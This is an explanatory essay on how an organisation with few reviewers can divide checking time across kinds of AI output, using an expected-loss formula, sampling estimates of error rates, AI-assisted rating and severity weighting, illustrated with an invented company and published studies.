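# Allocating verification effort across domains by the expected cost of undetected AI errors

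## What does a reviewer with limited time have to decide?

Verification means checking an AI system's output before anyone relies on it. A company may use one AI system to draft letters, build spreadsheets, summarise contracts and write code, but have only a few people to check the results, too few to read everything. If they spend the month on the letters, they will miss errors in the contract summaries and the code. Allocating verification effort means dividing the reviewers' time among these kinds of work so that the errors they miss cost as little as possible.

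How a reviewer divides limited time matters because AI systems are more reliable at some tasks than others, some mistakes do more harm, and some checks take longer. Reliability can vary even within one piece of work. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted peer review, splits a review into ten aspects because a language model's judgments may be reliable on a paper's experimental design but very uncertain on whether the evidence supports the claims.

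The shortage of checking time is easiest to measure in software, where every change leaves a record. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at one mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026, during which its technology chief asked engineers to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The share of changes reviewed by at least one human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. Developers did not start reversing a larger share of changes, which counts against a sudden drop in quality, though they reverse a change only after somebody notices a problem. The company was unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on coding tools, so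 the shortage of review time may be milder elsewhere.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion but isolates review less well. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that code output per engineer at the company grew 200% in a year and that review became a bottleneck, though Anthropic had a reason to stress the problem because it was announcing a review product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) estimates that, among more than 100,000 developers, AI tools raised commits (saved bundles of code changes) by 180% and software releases by 30%. Review is one of several human stages between a commit and a release, so it accounts for only part of that gap.

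Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a general economic theory around this shortage. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result depends on an expert's wage, the expert's experience, and how long the outcome takes to become known. More computing power does little to change any of these. Experience makes an expert faster, but verification becomes more expensive if wages rise faster than speed. A company can safely hand over a task only if the machine does it for less than a human wage and a human can verify it for less than the company is willing to spend on verification. As machine output grows, human verification becomes the scarce input, and the value that AI adds cannot exceed what people can verify. Catalini and colleagues conclude that "rationing and sampling is inevitable".

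Catalini and colleagues' argument is theoretical. They assume the shape of the cost curves and do not estimate them from data. AI can do checking too, and the company that He and colleagues studied automated much of its checking. But Catalini and colleagues argue that a checking system may share blind spots with the system that produced the work, and so miss the errors it makes. How often this happens is an empirical question, but if an automated check misses some errors, somebody still has to decide which outputs a person should also read. A department with two reviewers needs to accept only the modest claim that checking everything takes more time than it has. The theory offers little detail on what to do then. It sorts tasks by whether verification is affordable, which does not tell a manager how to split a fixed number of hours among several tasks that are all worth verifying. He and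 colleagues list the allocation of scarce human attention among the open questions.

### From errors to expected loss

Calculating how to divide reviewer time among domains requires defining three terms. A domain is a kind of work, such as contract summaries, whose outputs are similar enough to share an error rate and a typical cost of error. In a check, a person or tool examines one output to find and correct errors before anyone uses it. The checking budget is the total reviewer time available in a period.

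The error rate, p, is the share of a domain's outputs that contain an error that matters. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, gives a practical test for such errors by defining a defect as whatever the task's owner would send back, such as a wrong figure, a failing test or a fabricated citation. A clumsy sentence in a letter usually doesn't count.

Severity, s, is the average cost of an error that reaches use. It includes the time later spent correcting the error and the error's other consequences. *Queue & AI* (2026), which models an office where AI drafts queue for human review, counts escalation, harm to customers, legal exposure and audit costs among these consequences.

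The detection chance, q, is the probability that a check finds an error if there is one. It depends on the length and kind of check, since a reviewer who reads for twenty minutes will usually find more errors than one who skims for two.

Expected loss is the average cost of undetected errors, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Engineers have worked with these quantities for decades in failure mode and effects analysis, a method that grew out of US military procedures of 1949. They commonly rank the ways a machine can fail by multiplying scores for severity, likelihood and the chance that nobody notices in time, each rated on a short scale. Probabilities and dollar costs take more effort to estimate, but a reviewer can add the results across domains.

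The formula follows from what can happen to a single output. It causes a loss only if it contains an error and the error reaches use. Suppose reviewers check a fraction f of a domain's outputs and pick them at random. An error then reaches use in one of two ways: nobody checks the output, which has probability 1 − f, or somebody checks it and misses the error, which has probability f × (1 − q). The two add up to 1 − f × q. So the expected loss in a domain is the number of outputs, times the share of them with an error, times the average cost of an error, times the share of errors that slip through. With n for the number of outputs, and summing over all domains:

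**loss = Σ n × p × s × (1 − f × q)**

The loss in each domain is n × p × s if reviewers check nothing (f = 0) and falls to n × p × s × (1 − q) if they check everything (f = 1).

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a paper about patent offices, courts and journals that AI-written submissions threaten to overwhelm, gives the closest published formula. It estimates the number of undetected errors in a period as V × p × (1 − d), where V is the volume of submissions, p the error rate and d the probability that reviewers detect an error. Writing d as f × q separates how much reviewers check (f) from how well they check (q), and multiplying by severity converts the number of errors into a monetary cost. Naito also notes that no allocation problem arises if volume times the minutes each item needs does not exceed the reviewer minutes available. Above that limit, some outputs go unreviewed or each gets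 a less thorough review. Naito would limit the inflow. A company that orders its own AI outputs could do that too, but it would still have to decide how to check what it produces.

Under Naito's expression, an institution records only V × p × d errors. A team that checks less therefore finds fewer errors, and may read the shorter list as an improvement.

### One month in an invented company

Consider a company in which one AI system produces four kinds of output every month. The figures are invented.

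| Domain | Outputs (n) | Error rate (p) | Severity (s) | Detection chance (q) | Minutes per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 5,000 | 2% | $50 | 0.9 | 3 |
| Spreadsheets | 1,000 | 5% | $1,000 | 0.6 | 15 |
| Contract summaries | 500 | 8% | $5,000 | 0.7 | 20 |
| Code changes | 2,000 | 1% | $2,000 | 0.5 | 20 |

With no checks, the letters contain 100 errors on average, which cost the company $5,000. The spreadsheets contain 50 errors costing $50,000, the contract summaries contain 40 costing $200,000, and the code changes contain 20 costing $40,000. The total expected loss is $295,000. Letters account for nearly half of the errors but less than 2% of the loss, so the number of errors in a domain is a poor guide to how much they cost.

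Checking every output would take 80,000 minutes: 15,000 for the letters, 15,000 for the spreadsheets, 10,000 for the contract summaries and 40,000 for the code. This would prevent $194,500 of the expected loss. The other $100,500 would remain because reviewers would still miss 52 of the 210 errors. Checking half of the spreadsheets would take 7,500 minutes and reduce the expected loss from spreadsheets from $50,000 to $50,000 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.6) = $35,000.

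### What the formula assumes

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so that one bad contract summary makes the next no more likely to be bad. AI systems can easily violate this assumption. A model that misreads a certain renewal clause may misread it in every contract that contains it. Clustering doesn't change the expected number of errors, because averages add up whether or not the events are connected, but it makes the number of errors vary far more from month to month. The company might see almost no contract errors for half a year and then a hundred at once. The total cost may also exceed the sum of the individual costs, since a hundred clients with the same complaint can do more damage than a hundred unrelated errors. A reviewer who finds one clustered error also learns where to look for others, a benefit the formula leaves out.

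Besides independence, the formula depends on two smaller conditions. The first is similar to Lijo's assumption that a draft contains at most one defect that matters, because a reviewer may fix one wrong figure and pass the output on with a second. The second is that reviewers pick outputs at random within a domain. The reviewers in *Queue & AI* instead use warning signs in the task and the draft to decide which outputs to check more closely. If the signs are any good, the outputs they check contain more errors than the domain's average, and a given number of checks prevents more loss than the formula predicts.

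The calculation uses one average cost for all errors in a domain. An average of $5,000 per contract error could mean 40 errors of about $5,000 each, or 39 errors of $1,000 and one of $161,000. The difference doesn't matter if reviewers are equally likely to catch small and large errors. But if they catch 28 of the 40, as a detection chance of 0.7 implies, and always miss the large one, a full check of the contract summaries prevents $28,000 in losses rather than $140,000.

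The formula also assumes that every error a reviewer finds gets corrected, and that correcting it takes no effort. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) drops both assumptions. In its model, a worker who detects an AI error redoes the task by hand, with all the effort that takes, and may also get it wrong. We can allow for failed repairs by multiplying the chance of detecting an error by the chance of repairing it successfully. The paper's example uses workers who succeed at a task 75% of the time. That rate is illustrative, not measured, but at 75% the loss that a full check of the contract summaries prevents would fall from $140,000 to $105,000.

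The value of catching an error also depends on the cost of repairing it. Lijo assigns a repair cost to a defect that is found and a larger downstream cost to one that escapes, so finding a defect saves only the difference. In one of his examples, repair takes 10 minutes and an escaped defect takes up 600, so ignoring the repair changes little. Repair costs matter more when the error is less expensive. If rewriting a faulty letter takes $20 of somebody's time, catching a $50 error is worth $30. If the reviewers do the repairs themselves, they also have less time for checking.

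False alarms need their own term because they arise from outputs that contain no error. A reviewer who sends back a sound letter causes a delay and an unnecessary rewrite, and neither the error rate nor the detection chance reflects this. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), which concerns AI-generated solutions to scientific problems, treats the two kinds of mistake separately. Its method rejects as many invalid solutions as possible while keeping the rate of wrongly rejected valid ones below a set limit. Valid solutions are rare in that setting, so losing one is a serious loss. In an office, most outputs are sound, so even a low false alarm rate can produce many false alarms. Of the 5,000 letters, 4,900 contain no error. If reviewers read them all and wrongly flagged 2% of the sound ones, they would raise 98 false alarms and find 90 real errors. The extra expected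 cost in a domain is the number of sound outputs that reviewers check, n × f × (1 − p), times the chance of a false alarm, times the cost of each one. The monthly example sets this cost and the cost of repairs to zero.

### The choice

The company's reviewers have 20,000 minutes a month (about 333 hours), a quarter of what checking every output would take. The formula leaves out their pay because the company has already committed to it. The time spent in each domain is the number of outputs times the fraction checked times the minutes per check, and the total across the four domains cannot exceed 20,000 minutes.

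The reviewers have to decide what fraction of the outputs to check in each of the four domains. They could check every letter and a third of the spreadsheets, or half of the code changes and nothing else, or a quarter of the outputs in every domain. Each of these plans uses the whole budget, but their expected losses differ.

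## How do AI error rates differ between domains, and how can they be measured?

The reviewers in the invented company could compare plans because they had an error rate for every domain, but a real company has to estimate those rates. Published tests are the obvious starting point, and they show that reliability varies greatly between kinds of work. A company can rarely learn the rate in a particular office from these tests, so it also has to sample its own outputs.

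### How much does reliability vary?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports how often the company's coding agents, AI systems that write and run code over many steps, completed tasks for its researchers without help. The agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. The same research staff set all three kinds of task, so much of the gap probably comes from differences between the tasks.

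Rates differ less between broader categories. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists OpenAI's estimates for August to October 2026 as 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Domains should be drawn narrowly because broad averages can hide large differences. If a company put monitoring and launching into one domain, the combined error rate would be too high for monitoring and too low for launching, so reviewers would spend too much time on monitoring and too little on launching.

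Few offices train AI models. For fields such as law and health, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, tested 36 models on 6,000 factual questions from 42 topics in six domains. The models had to answer from memory, without documents or web search, and could decline to answer. The test's index subtracts wrong answers from right ones:

**index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions**

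A model scores 0 if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones, or if it declines every question. No model led in every domain. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences; GPT-5.1 led in business; and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast came sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics, so a company that chose by overall rank could overlook a good model for its field.

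Those models are now old. The test's leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, covers newer ones and still breaks results down by domain, but it rescales scores within each domain, from the weakest model to the strongest. A company can therefore use it to pick a model for legal questions, but not to tell whether that model errs more often in law than in health, which the company needs to know to divide its checking time.

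Scores from separate tests don't reliably show how error rates differ between domains. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of AI, covers tax and finance with TaxEval, MortgageTax, CorpFin and Finance Agent, and law with CaseLaw and LegalBench. If a model scored ten points higher on a tax test than on a legal one, the reason might be that the tax questions were easier.

A model that answers a question correctly once may fail on the next try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models repeatedly on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. The prompts were grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to answer every variant in a family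 correctly on every repeat. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, so a company should perhaps expect more errors when its AI reads scanned invoices or charts than when it reads plain text.

Small error rates also add up within a single output. Suppose an AI system summarises a 20-clause contract with a 3% error rate per clause. If the errors are independent, only 0.97²⁰, or 54%, of its summaries will have every clause right. The error rate p, which counts whole outputs, could therefore be as high as 46% if every mistake matters.

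### Why is a benchmark score a poor estimate of a company's own error rate?

People who design tests look for questions that models get wrong. Jackson and colleagues filtered their questions to keep them hard for the best models. Kelly and colleagues accepted an initial prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. Ordinary letters aren't filtered this way, so the error rate on a hard test will often overstate the error rate on them. It can also understate the error rate on other work. Each AA-Omniscience question has a short, exact answer, while a contract summary may depend on a renewal clause in an appendix.

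The error rate also depends on what counts as an error. In autumn 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the AA-Omniscience leaderboard, at 67%, and an index of 43. These figures imply that it answered about 24% of the questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered the other 9%. Its error rate is therefore 24% if only wrong answers count as errors and 33% if declined and partial answers count too. The leaderboard's "hallucination rate" divides wrong answers by all answers that were not fully correct, which gives about 73%. The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two models. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently and costs 20 percent more* reports that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model at its release (57%) but a hallucination rate of 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7.

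Standards differ just as much for written work with citations. HalluHard, a test of multi-turn conversations about law, research, medicine and programming, measures whether cited sources exist and whether they support the claims. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports results on research questions for Claude Opus 4.5, which has since been superseded. With web search, 7% of its references failed the check for existence, and 29.5% of its claims failed the check for support. A reviewer who only confirmed that the sources exist would find an error rate about a quarter as high as a reviewer who read them.

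OpenAI's success rates don't show how many errors go undetected, because some failures are obvious, such as when the program crashes or the agent stops and asks for help. These failures take up time, but people notice them, so a success rate of 25% doesn't mean that 75% of the outputs contain a hidden error. OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), explains how the company judged success up to July. An AI classifier decided whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. The error rate depends heavily on whether such tasks are defined as successes or as errors that somebody caught in time.

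Model updates quickly make published figures obsolete. Between March and October 2026, the success rate on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% to 46%. Part of the rise may come from the choice of tasks, since the September report found that researchers were changing what they delegated. The best AA-Omniscience index score rose from 4.8 in November 2025 to 44 for GPT-6 Astra less than a year later. Artificial Analysis (2026) then revised the test in October 2026, removing questions that had become too easy or that anyone could look up, adding new ones, and rewriting those that were ambiguous or wrong. Scores from before and after the revision are not strictly comparable.

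Benchmarks are still useful before a company has its own data. A large gap on the same scale between two kinds of work, such as monitoring and launching training runs, is a reason to start by sampling the kind the AI does worse. But the numbers in the loss formula should come from the company's own outputs.

### How does a company measure its own error rate?

The basic method is for the company to list each domain's outputs for the month, draw a random sample from each list and have reviewers check the sample against a written definition of an error. One such definition is Lijo's test, which counts an output as an error if the task's owner would send it back. The error rate in each sample is an estimate of the domain's error rate.

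Selecting drafts at random avoids selection bias in the estimated error rate. If reviewers instead choose drafts that look suspicious, the error rate among those drafts overstates the rate in the whole domain. A list of customer complaints understates it, because customers don't notice every error or report every one they notice. If reviewers already choose drafts for routine checks at random, the company can estimate the error rate from those checks at no extra cost.

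Suppose reviewers read 100 of the 500 contract summaries and find errors in 8. The estimated error rate is 8%, but another 100 summaries would probably have given a different number. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of samples. Here the interval runs from about 4% to 15%. At $5,000 per error, the expected monthly loss without checks is between about $100,000 and $375,000.

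More checks narrow the interval slowly, because its width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. If reviewers read four times as many summaries, 400, and found 32 errors, the interval would be half as wide, running from about 6% to 11%. At 20 minutes per summary, this would take 8,000 of the 20,000 minutes in the monthly budget. The extra precision is worth that time only if it would change how the company allocates its reviewers' time.

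### What if the sample contains no errors?

A clean sample is the result people most often misread. Finding no errors in 50 code changes does not prove that the code is fine. If 1% of changes contain an error, as in the invented company, the chance that a sample of 50 contains no errors is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%.

The rule of three gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample. If the error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The rule looks for the p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

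**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n × p ≈ 3 and

**p ≈ 3 / n**

If reviewers find no errors in 300 checks, the true error rate could still be close to 1%, and after only 50 such checks it could be about 6%. For 2,000 code changes a month at $2,000 per error, a 6% rate means an expected loss of $240,000 rather than the $40,000 in the example. To bring the upper limit down to 1%, reviewers would have to read 300 changes without finding an error, which takes 100 hours at 20 minutes each. A company therefore needs many more checks to establish that a domain's error rate is low than to discover that it is high.

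When errors are clustered, these limits are less reliable for later months than for the month sampled. A random sample of this month's outputs gives a sound estimate of this month's error rate, even if one misread clause caused most of the errors. It is weaker evidence about next month, when the company may receive more contracts with that clause, or none. A model update weakens the evidence further, so it makes sense to record which model produced each sampled output and to start a new sample when the model changes.

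### How do you correct for errors that the checker missed?

So far the calculation has assumed that reviewers notice every error in the outputs they read. They don't. With a detection chance of 0.7 and a true error rate of 8%, they will find an error in only 0.08 × 0.7 = 5.6% of the contract summaries. To recover the true rate, the company divides the rate it observes by the detection chance:

**p = share of checks that find an error / q**

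If checks catch 70% of errors and 6 checks in 100 find one, the corrected estimate of the error rate is 6% / 0.7, or 8.6%. Both ends of the confidence interval need the same correction, and so does the upper bound from the rule of three. A check of a code change catches only half of the errors, so 300 checks that find no errors are compatible with an error rate of up to nearly 2%, whereas the uncorrected rule gives 1%.

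The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of q, the chance of detecting an error. If q could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, the observed error rate of 6% corresponds to a true rate between 12% and 6.7%, and reading more summaries won't narrow that range. A company can reduce the problem by having two people read the sampled outputs slowly, which brings q closer to 1.

False alarms push the estimate in the other direction. Take the case in which reviewers find 90 real errors among the 5,000 letters and raise 98 false alarms. They flag 188 letters, or 3.8%. Dividing by 0.9 gives 4.2%, twice the true rate of 2%. With a for the chance that a reviewer flags a sound output, the full correction is

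**p = (share flagged − a) / (q − a)**

For the letters this is (0.0376 − 0.02) / (0.9 − 0.02) = 0.02, the right answer. In practice it's usually simpler to have somebody confirm each flagged error before counting it, which can remove false alarms but doesn't find missed errors.

Some decisions don't need the correction because they depend on the loss that one more check prevents. That loss is p × q × s, and p × q is the share of checks that find an error. A company that samples with its ordinary kind of check can get that share from its records. It needs q separately to estimate how much loss remains after checking.

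### How can an AI rater make a small sample go further?

Human checks are expensive, while an AI rater can judge thousands of outputs for little money. But the AI rater may be biased. It may flag sound clauses or pass wrong figures, and judging more outputs doesn't remove the bias. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines AI verdicts with a small number of human labels to estimate the error rate. The AI verdicts make the estimate more precise, and the human labels correct their bias.

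For the contract summaries, it could work as follows:

1. The AI rater judges all 500 summaries and flags 55 of them, or 11%.
2. Reviewers draw 100 of the 500 at random and label them without looking at the AI's verdicts.
3. The company compares the two sets of verdicts on those 100 summaries.
4. It subtracts the AI rater's average bias in the sample from the 11%.

Suppose the comparison looks like this:

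| | Reviewers find an error | Reviewers find no error |
|---|---|---|
| AI rater flags the summary | 7 | 3 |
| AI rater passes the summary | 1 | 89 |

The AI rater flagged 10 of the 100 summaries and the reviewers flagged 8, so the rater's figure is 2 percentage points too high. The corrected estimate for the domain is 11% − 2% = 9%.

The subtraction works however biased the rater is, because a random sample contains, on average, the same bias as the whole set. Adding the AI's verdicts on all 500 summaries makes the estimate more precise because chance then affects it mainly through the few summaries on which the rater and the reviewers disagree, rather than through how many faulty summaries happen to fall into the sample. In this example, the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, falls from about 2.7 points to about 2.2. Reviewers would need about 158 checks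 to reach the same precision on their own, so the AI rater saves them some 19 hours of reading.

The method treats the human labels as correct, so if the reviewers miss errors, the result must still be divided by q. Catalini and colleagues worried about blind spots that the AI rater shares with the system that produced the work. These do less damage here than in automated checking, because they make the estimate less precise but don't bias it unless the human reviewers share them too.

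### How should a company split its budget between the AI rater and people?

Earlier versions of the method left open how many of the AI-rated outputs people should also label. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the split that gives the most precise estimate for a fixed budget. They call the cheap rater "weak" and the expensive one "strong". The strong rater is often a person but can also be a larger AI model. When every output has the same chance of a strong rating, the best share to send to the strong rater is

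**share = √( (c / C) × D / (V − D) )**

Here c is the cost of a weak rating and C is the cost of a strong one. D is the average squared difference between the two ratings, and V is the variance of the strong ratings. For yes-or-no verdicts, D is the share of outputs on which the two ratings disagree, and V is p × (1 − p). People should label a larger share of outputs when their ratings cost little relative to the AI's, or when the AI rater often disagrees with them.

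In the contract example, D is 0.04 and V is 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.0736. If an AI rating costs 10 cents and a human check $20, the formula gives a share of about 7.7%, and the company would reach any given precision for about 62% of the cost of human checks alone. At that share, however, 100 human checks go with about 1,300 AI ratings, and the company produces only 500 contract summaries a month. Angelopoulos and colleagues assume an unlimited supply of outputs and leave limited supply to later work. This company would do best to have the AI rate every summary and its reviewers label as many as it can pay for.

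When D comes close to V, the formula's best share is 100%, which means people should label everything in the sample and the AI rater isn't worth using. For yes-or-no verdicts, the rater must disagree with the reviewers on roughly fewer outputs than there are errors, which is hard when errors are rare. Only 1% of the code changes contain an error, so a rater that wrongly flagged 2% of the sound changes would fail. Two refinements make this requirement less strict. The rater can give probabilities instead of verdicts, and power tuning, a technique Angelopoulos and colleagues also use, can reduce the weight of a poor rater's scores. Even so, the method helps least where errors are rare, which is also where plain sampling needs the most checks.

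Angelopoulos and colleagues also derive a version that sends more of the difficult outputs to the strong rater. An output's chance of selection rises with the weak rater's expected error on it, and above a threshold the strong rater always checks it. To keep the estimate unbiased, the method weights each correction by one over the chance of selection, so a correction to an output with a 10% chance counts ten times. The same weighting lets a company check suspicious outputs more often and still estimate its overall error rate, provided every output has a known chance of selection above zero.

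They tested both versions on real data. In one experiment, they estimated how often raters preferred GPT-4's answers to Claude 2.1's, using conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The weak rater was a small Gemma model, and the strong rater was the majority of ten judgments by the larger Gemini 1.5 Flash. They set the split using comparisons between other models. To reduce the typical error to 5 percentage points, the targeted version needed about 40% of the budget that strong ratings alone required. It needed about 50% on a subset with only the clearest and least clear comparisons.

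Another experiment is closer to office work. People had labelled whether a system's answers were correct and supported by a cited document, and an older language model served as the weak rater. Angelopoulos and colleagues had no similar data to learn from, so they had to use the first 200 human labels to set the split. The method still improved on human labels alone, but targeting the difficult answers added little to a fixed share, because the weak rater's estimates of its own uncertainty hardly varied across answers. The fixed share, which needs no such estimates, beat strong ratings alone in all their experiments. Collecting 200 labels for the contract summaries would take the invented company 4,000 minutes, a fifth of its monthly budget, though the reviewers would also find and correct errors in that time.

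## How is the cost of an error set?

A company can check a random sample of its AI's contract summaries to learn how often they contain mistakes, but the sample won't show what those mistakes cost. A reviewer can spot a wrong renewal date, but its consequences may appear months later at a client's office. The company therefore has to estimate the cost of a mistake, or severity, s, separately. Severity deserves as much care as the error rate, since doubling either doubles the expected loss.

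### What belongs in the cost of an error?

Severity is an average over everything that can happen once an error reaches use. Suppose the invented company traces its past contract errors and sorts them by outcome:

| What happens | Share of errors | Cost to the company | Cost to the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague notices the error later and corrects it | 70% | $200 | $0 |
| The client acts on it and has to renegotiate | 28% | $3,000 | $4,000 |
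| The client misses a deadline and a dispute follows | 2% | $60,000 | $85,000 |

Adding the two costs in each row and multiplying by the share of errors gives $140, $1,960 and $2,900. These add up to $5,000, the severity used in the monthly example.

The average cost of an error already includes the worst outcome in proportion to how often it happens. For contract errors, the worst outcome costs $145,000, and the 2% of errors that lead to it account for 58% of the cost. Using $145,000 for every contract error as a precaution would overstate the expected monthly loss from unchecked contract summaries, at $5.8 million instead of $200,000. Worst cases are also a poor way to compare domains, because almost any output, even a letter, could end in a lawsuit.

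The client bears more than half of the $5,000 cost. If the company counted only its own costs, it would set severity at $2,180, and contract errors would look less than half as important as they are.

When lawyers file AI-written briefs without checking them, their clients can bear the costs too. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a trademark case in New York in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in one brief did not exist. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself, and he filed false citations twice more. In February 2026 the court entered a default judgment against his client. In October it ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

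A lawyer's fine for an AI error does not necessarily reflect the client's loss. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports on a case in which ChatGPT had invented police testimony. An error like that could mean years in prison for the client. Pfefferkorn, in *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, looked at 114 US cases and points out that opposing lawyers also waste time searching for citations that don't exist. Judges complain that the problem distracts them from the merits of their cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025).

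A company has to decide how far along this chain to count costs, and it should stop at the same point in every domain. If it counted clients' losses from contract errors but not from spreadsheet errors, the two severities would not be comparable.

### How can different harms share one scale?

Money is the simplest scale when errors lead to refunds, rework or legal fees. It's harder to put a price on a leaked medical record. But the company needs only the ratios between severities to divide a fixed checking budget. If it doubled all four severities in the monthly example, every plan's expected loss would double and the best plan would stay the same. It needs dollar amounts to decide whether to hire more reviewers.

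One way to find a ratio is to state an exchange rate between two harms. A manager might prefer 400 faulty letters to one leak of a client's personal data, but prefer the leak to 600 faulty letters. At $50 per letter, the leak then counts as a cost of between $20,000 and $30,000. This is a value judgment, and another manager might give a different answer. Anyone who moves an hour of checking from letters to data protection makes the same kind of judgment implicitly, even if they refuse to name a rate.

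When there are many errors to assess, it's quicker to sort them into classes and give each class a weight. Suppose 80% of a domain's errors are minor, with a weight of 1, 18% are moderate, with a weight of 10, and 2% are severe, with a weight of 200. The average error is then 0.8 + 1.8 + 4 = 6.6 times as bad as a minor one.

The weights have to show how much worse one class is than another. The short scales common in failure mode and effects analysis may only rank the classes. If the team numbered its classes 1, 2 and 3 and used those numbers as weights, three minor errors would count as much as one severe error. The domain's severity would be 1.22, barely above the 1 for a domain with only minor errors.

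### How bad are AI errors in professional work?

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) sorted AI failures by severity. It is OpenAI's test of AI on tasks that professionals in 44 occupations based on their own work. Other professionals compared the AI's result with a human's, both unlabeled. The researchers then asked further experts how bad GPT-5's work was on the tasks where it had lost to the human. The middle two shares below were calculated by subtraction from the published ones.

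| Experts' rating of GPT-5's losing work | Share of ratings |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic: harmful or dangerously wrong | about 3% |
| Bad: unfit for use, but not dangerous | about 26% |
| Acceptable but subpar: usable, but weaker than the human's | about 48% |
| Better than the human's | about 23% |

These are shares of GPT-5's failures, not of all its work. GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons, so catastrophic failures made up at most about 2% of its work. Newer models have since replaced it, and the number and mix of failures may have changed. In the last row, nearly a quarter of the ratings reversed the original verdict, which shows how much experts disagree.

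The definition of an error determines whether the third class, work that is merely weaker than a colleague's, belongs in the severity calculation. Under Lijo's test, bad and catastrophic work counts as an error because the task's owner would send it back, but work in the third class might not. If only bad and catastrophic work counts, about one error in ten is catastrophic.

Calculating severity from these shares requires a cost for each class. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that a professional's time for one of these tasks costs $361 on average. If a bad result costs that much, because somebody has to redo the task, and a catastrophic result costs $10,000, the average error costs about $1,400. If a catastrophic result costs $100,000, the average is about $10,700. The average therefore depends mostly on the cost of catastrophic results, the rarest class. GDPval is little help in estimating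 it, because its examples of catastrophic work range from insulting a customer to recommending something that would cause physical harm, and these could differ in cost by a factor of thousands. A company that uses these classes would benefit from splitting the catastrophic one.

### How do physicians grade the harm in medical advice?

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, also gave their classes weights. They built the NOHARM test from 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists, ten for each of ten specialties. For each case they listed actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for a total of 4,249. Three physicians rated every action on a nine-point scale that covered the harm of taking a wrong action or leaving out a right one. An error counted as severe only if all three agreed. An AI grader then matched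 each model's advice to the list, and it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

In the study's 2026 revision, the best model's advice could cause severe harm in 2.9% of cases, and the worst model's in 24.6%. Advice to do nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. The comparison with doing nothing matters to a clinic deciding whether to use AI at all. For dividing checking time, the relevant cost is how much worse the outcome is when the advice is used with the error than when a reviewer corrects it first.

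Most of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test. In the study's first version, which tested older models, omissions made up about half of all harmful errors but 77% of the severe ones. The list of actions explains part of that share, since it would have been 64% for a program choosing at random. The AI grader was also strict and often counted advice as missing when a model had only implied it. Even so, a company that prices errors from the wrong statements in its records will probably set s too low, because omissions may cost more and may also be harder to detect.

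NOHARM's scoring gives mild, moderate and severe harms weights of 1, 8 and 24. Wu and colleagues chose these weights because small changes to them left the ranking of models stable, not because physicians judged a severe harm to be 24 times as bad as a mild one. Using them as costs would be a mistake. Suppose an AI made one severe error per 100 cases in cardiology and four moderate errors per 100 in dermatology. Under NOHARM's weights, dermatology would score worse, at 32 to cardiology's 24. If a severe harm had a weight of 100 instead, cardiology would score about three times as badly as dermatology. These error rates are invented because the study reports harm for all specialties together, and ten cases per specialty would be too few to rank them reliably.

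The physicians also rated only medical harm to the patient, so a clinic would have to add the cost of wasted tests, repeat appointments and legal claims.

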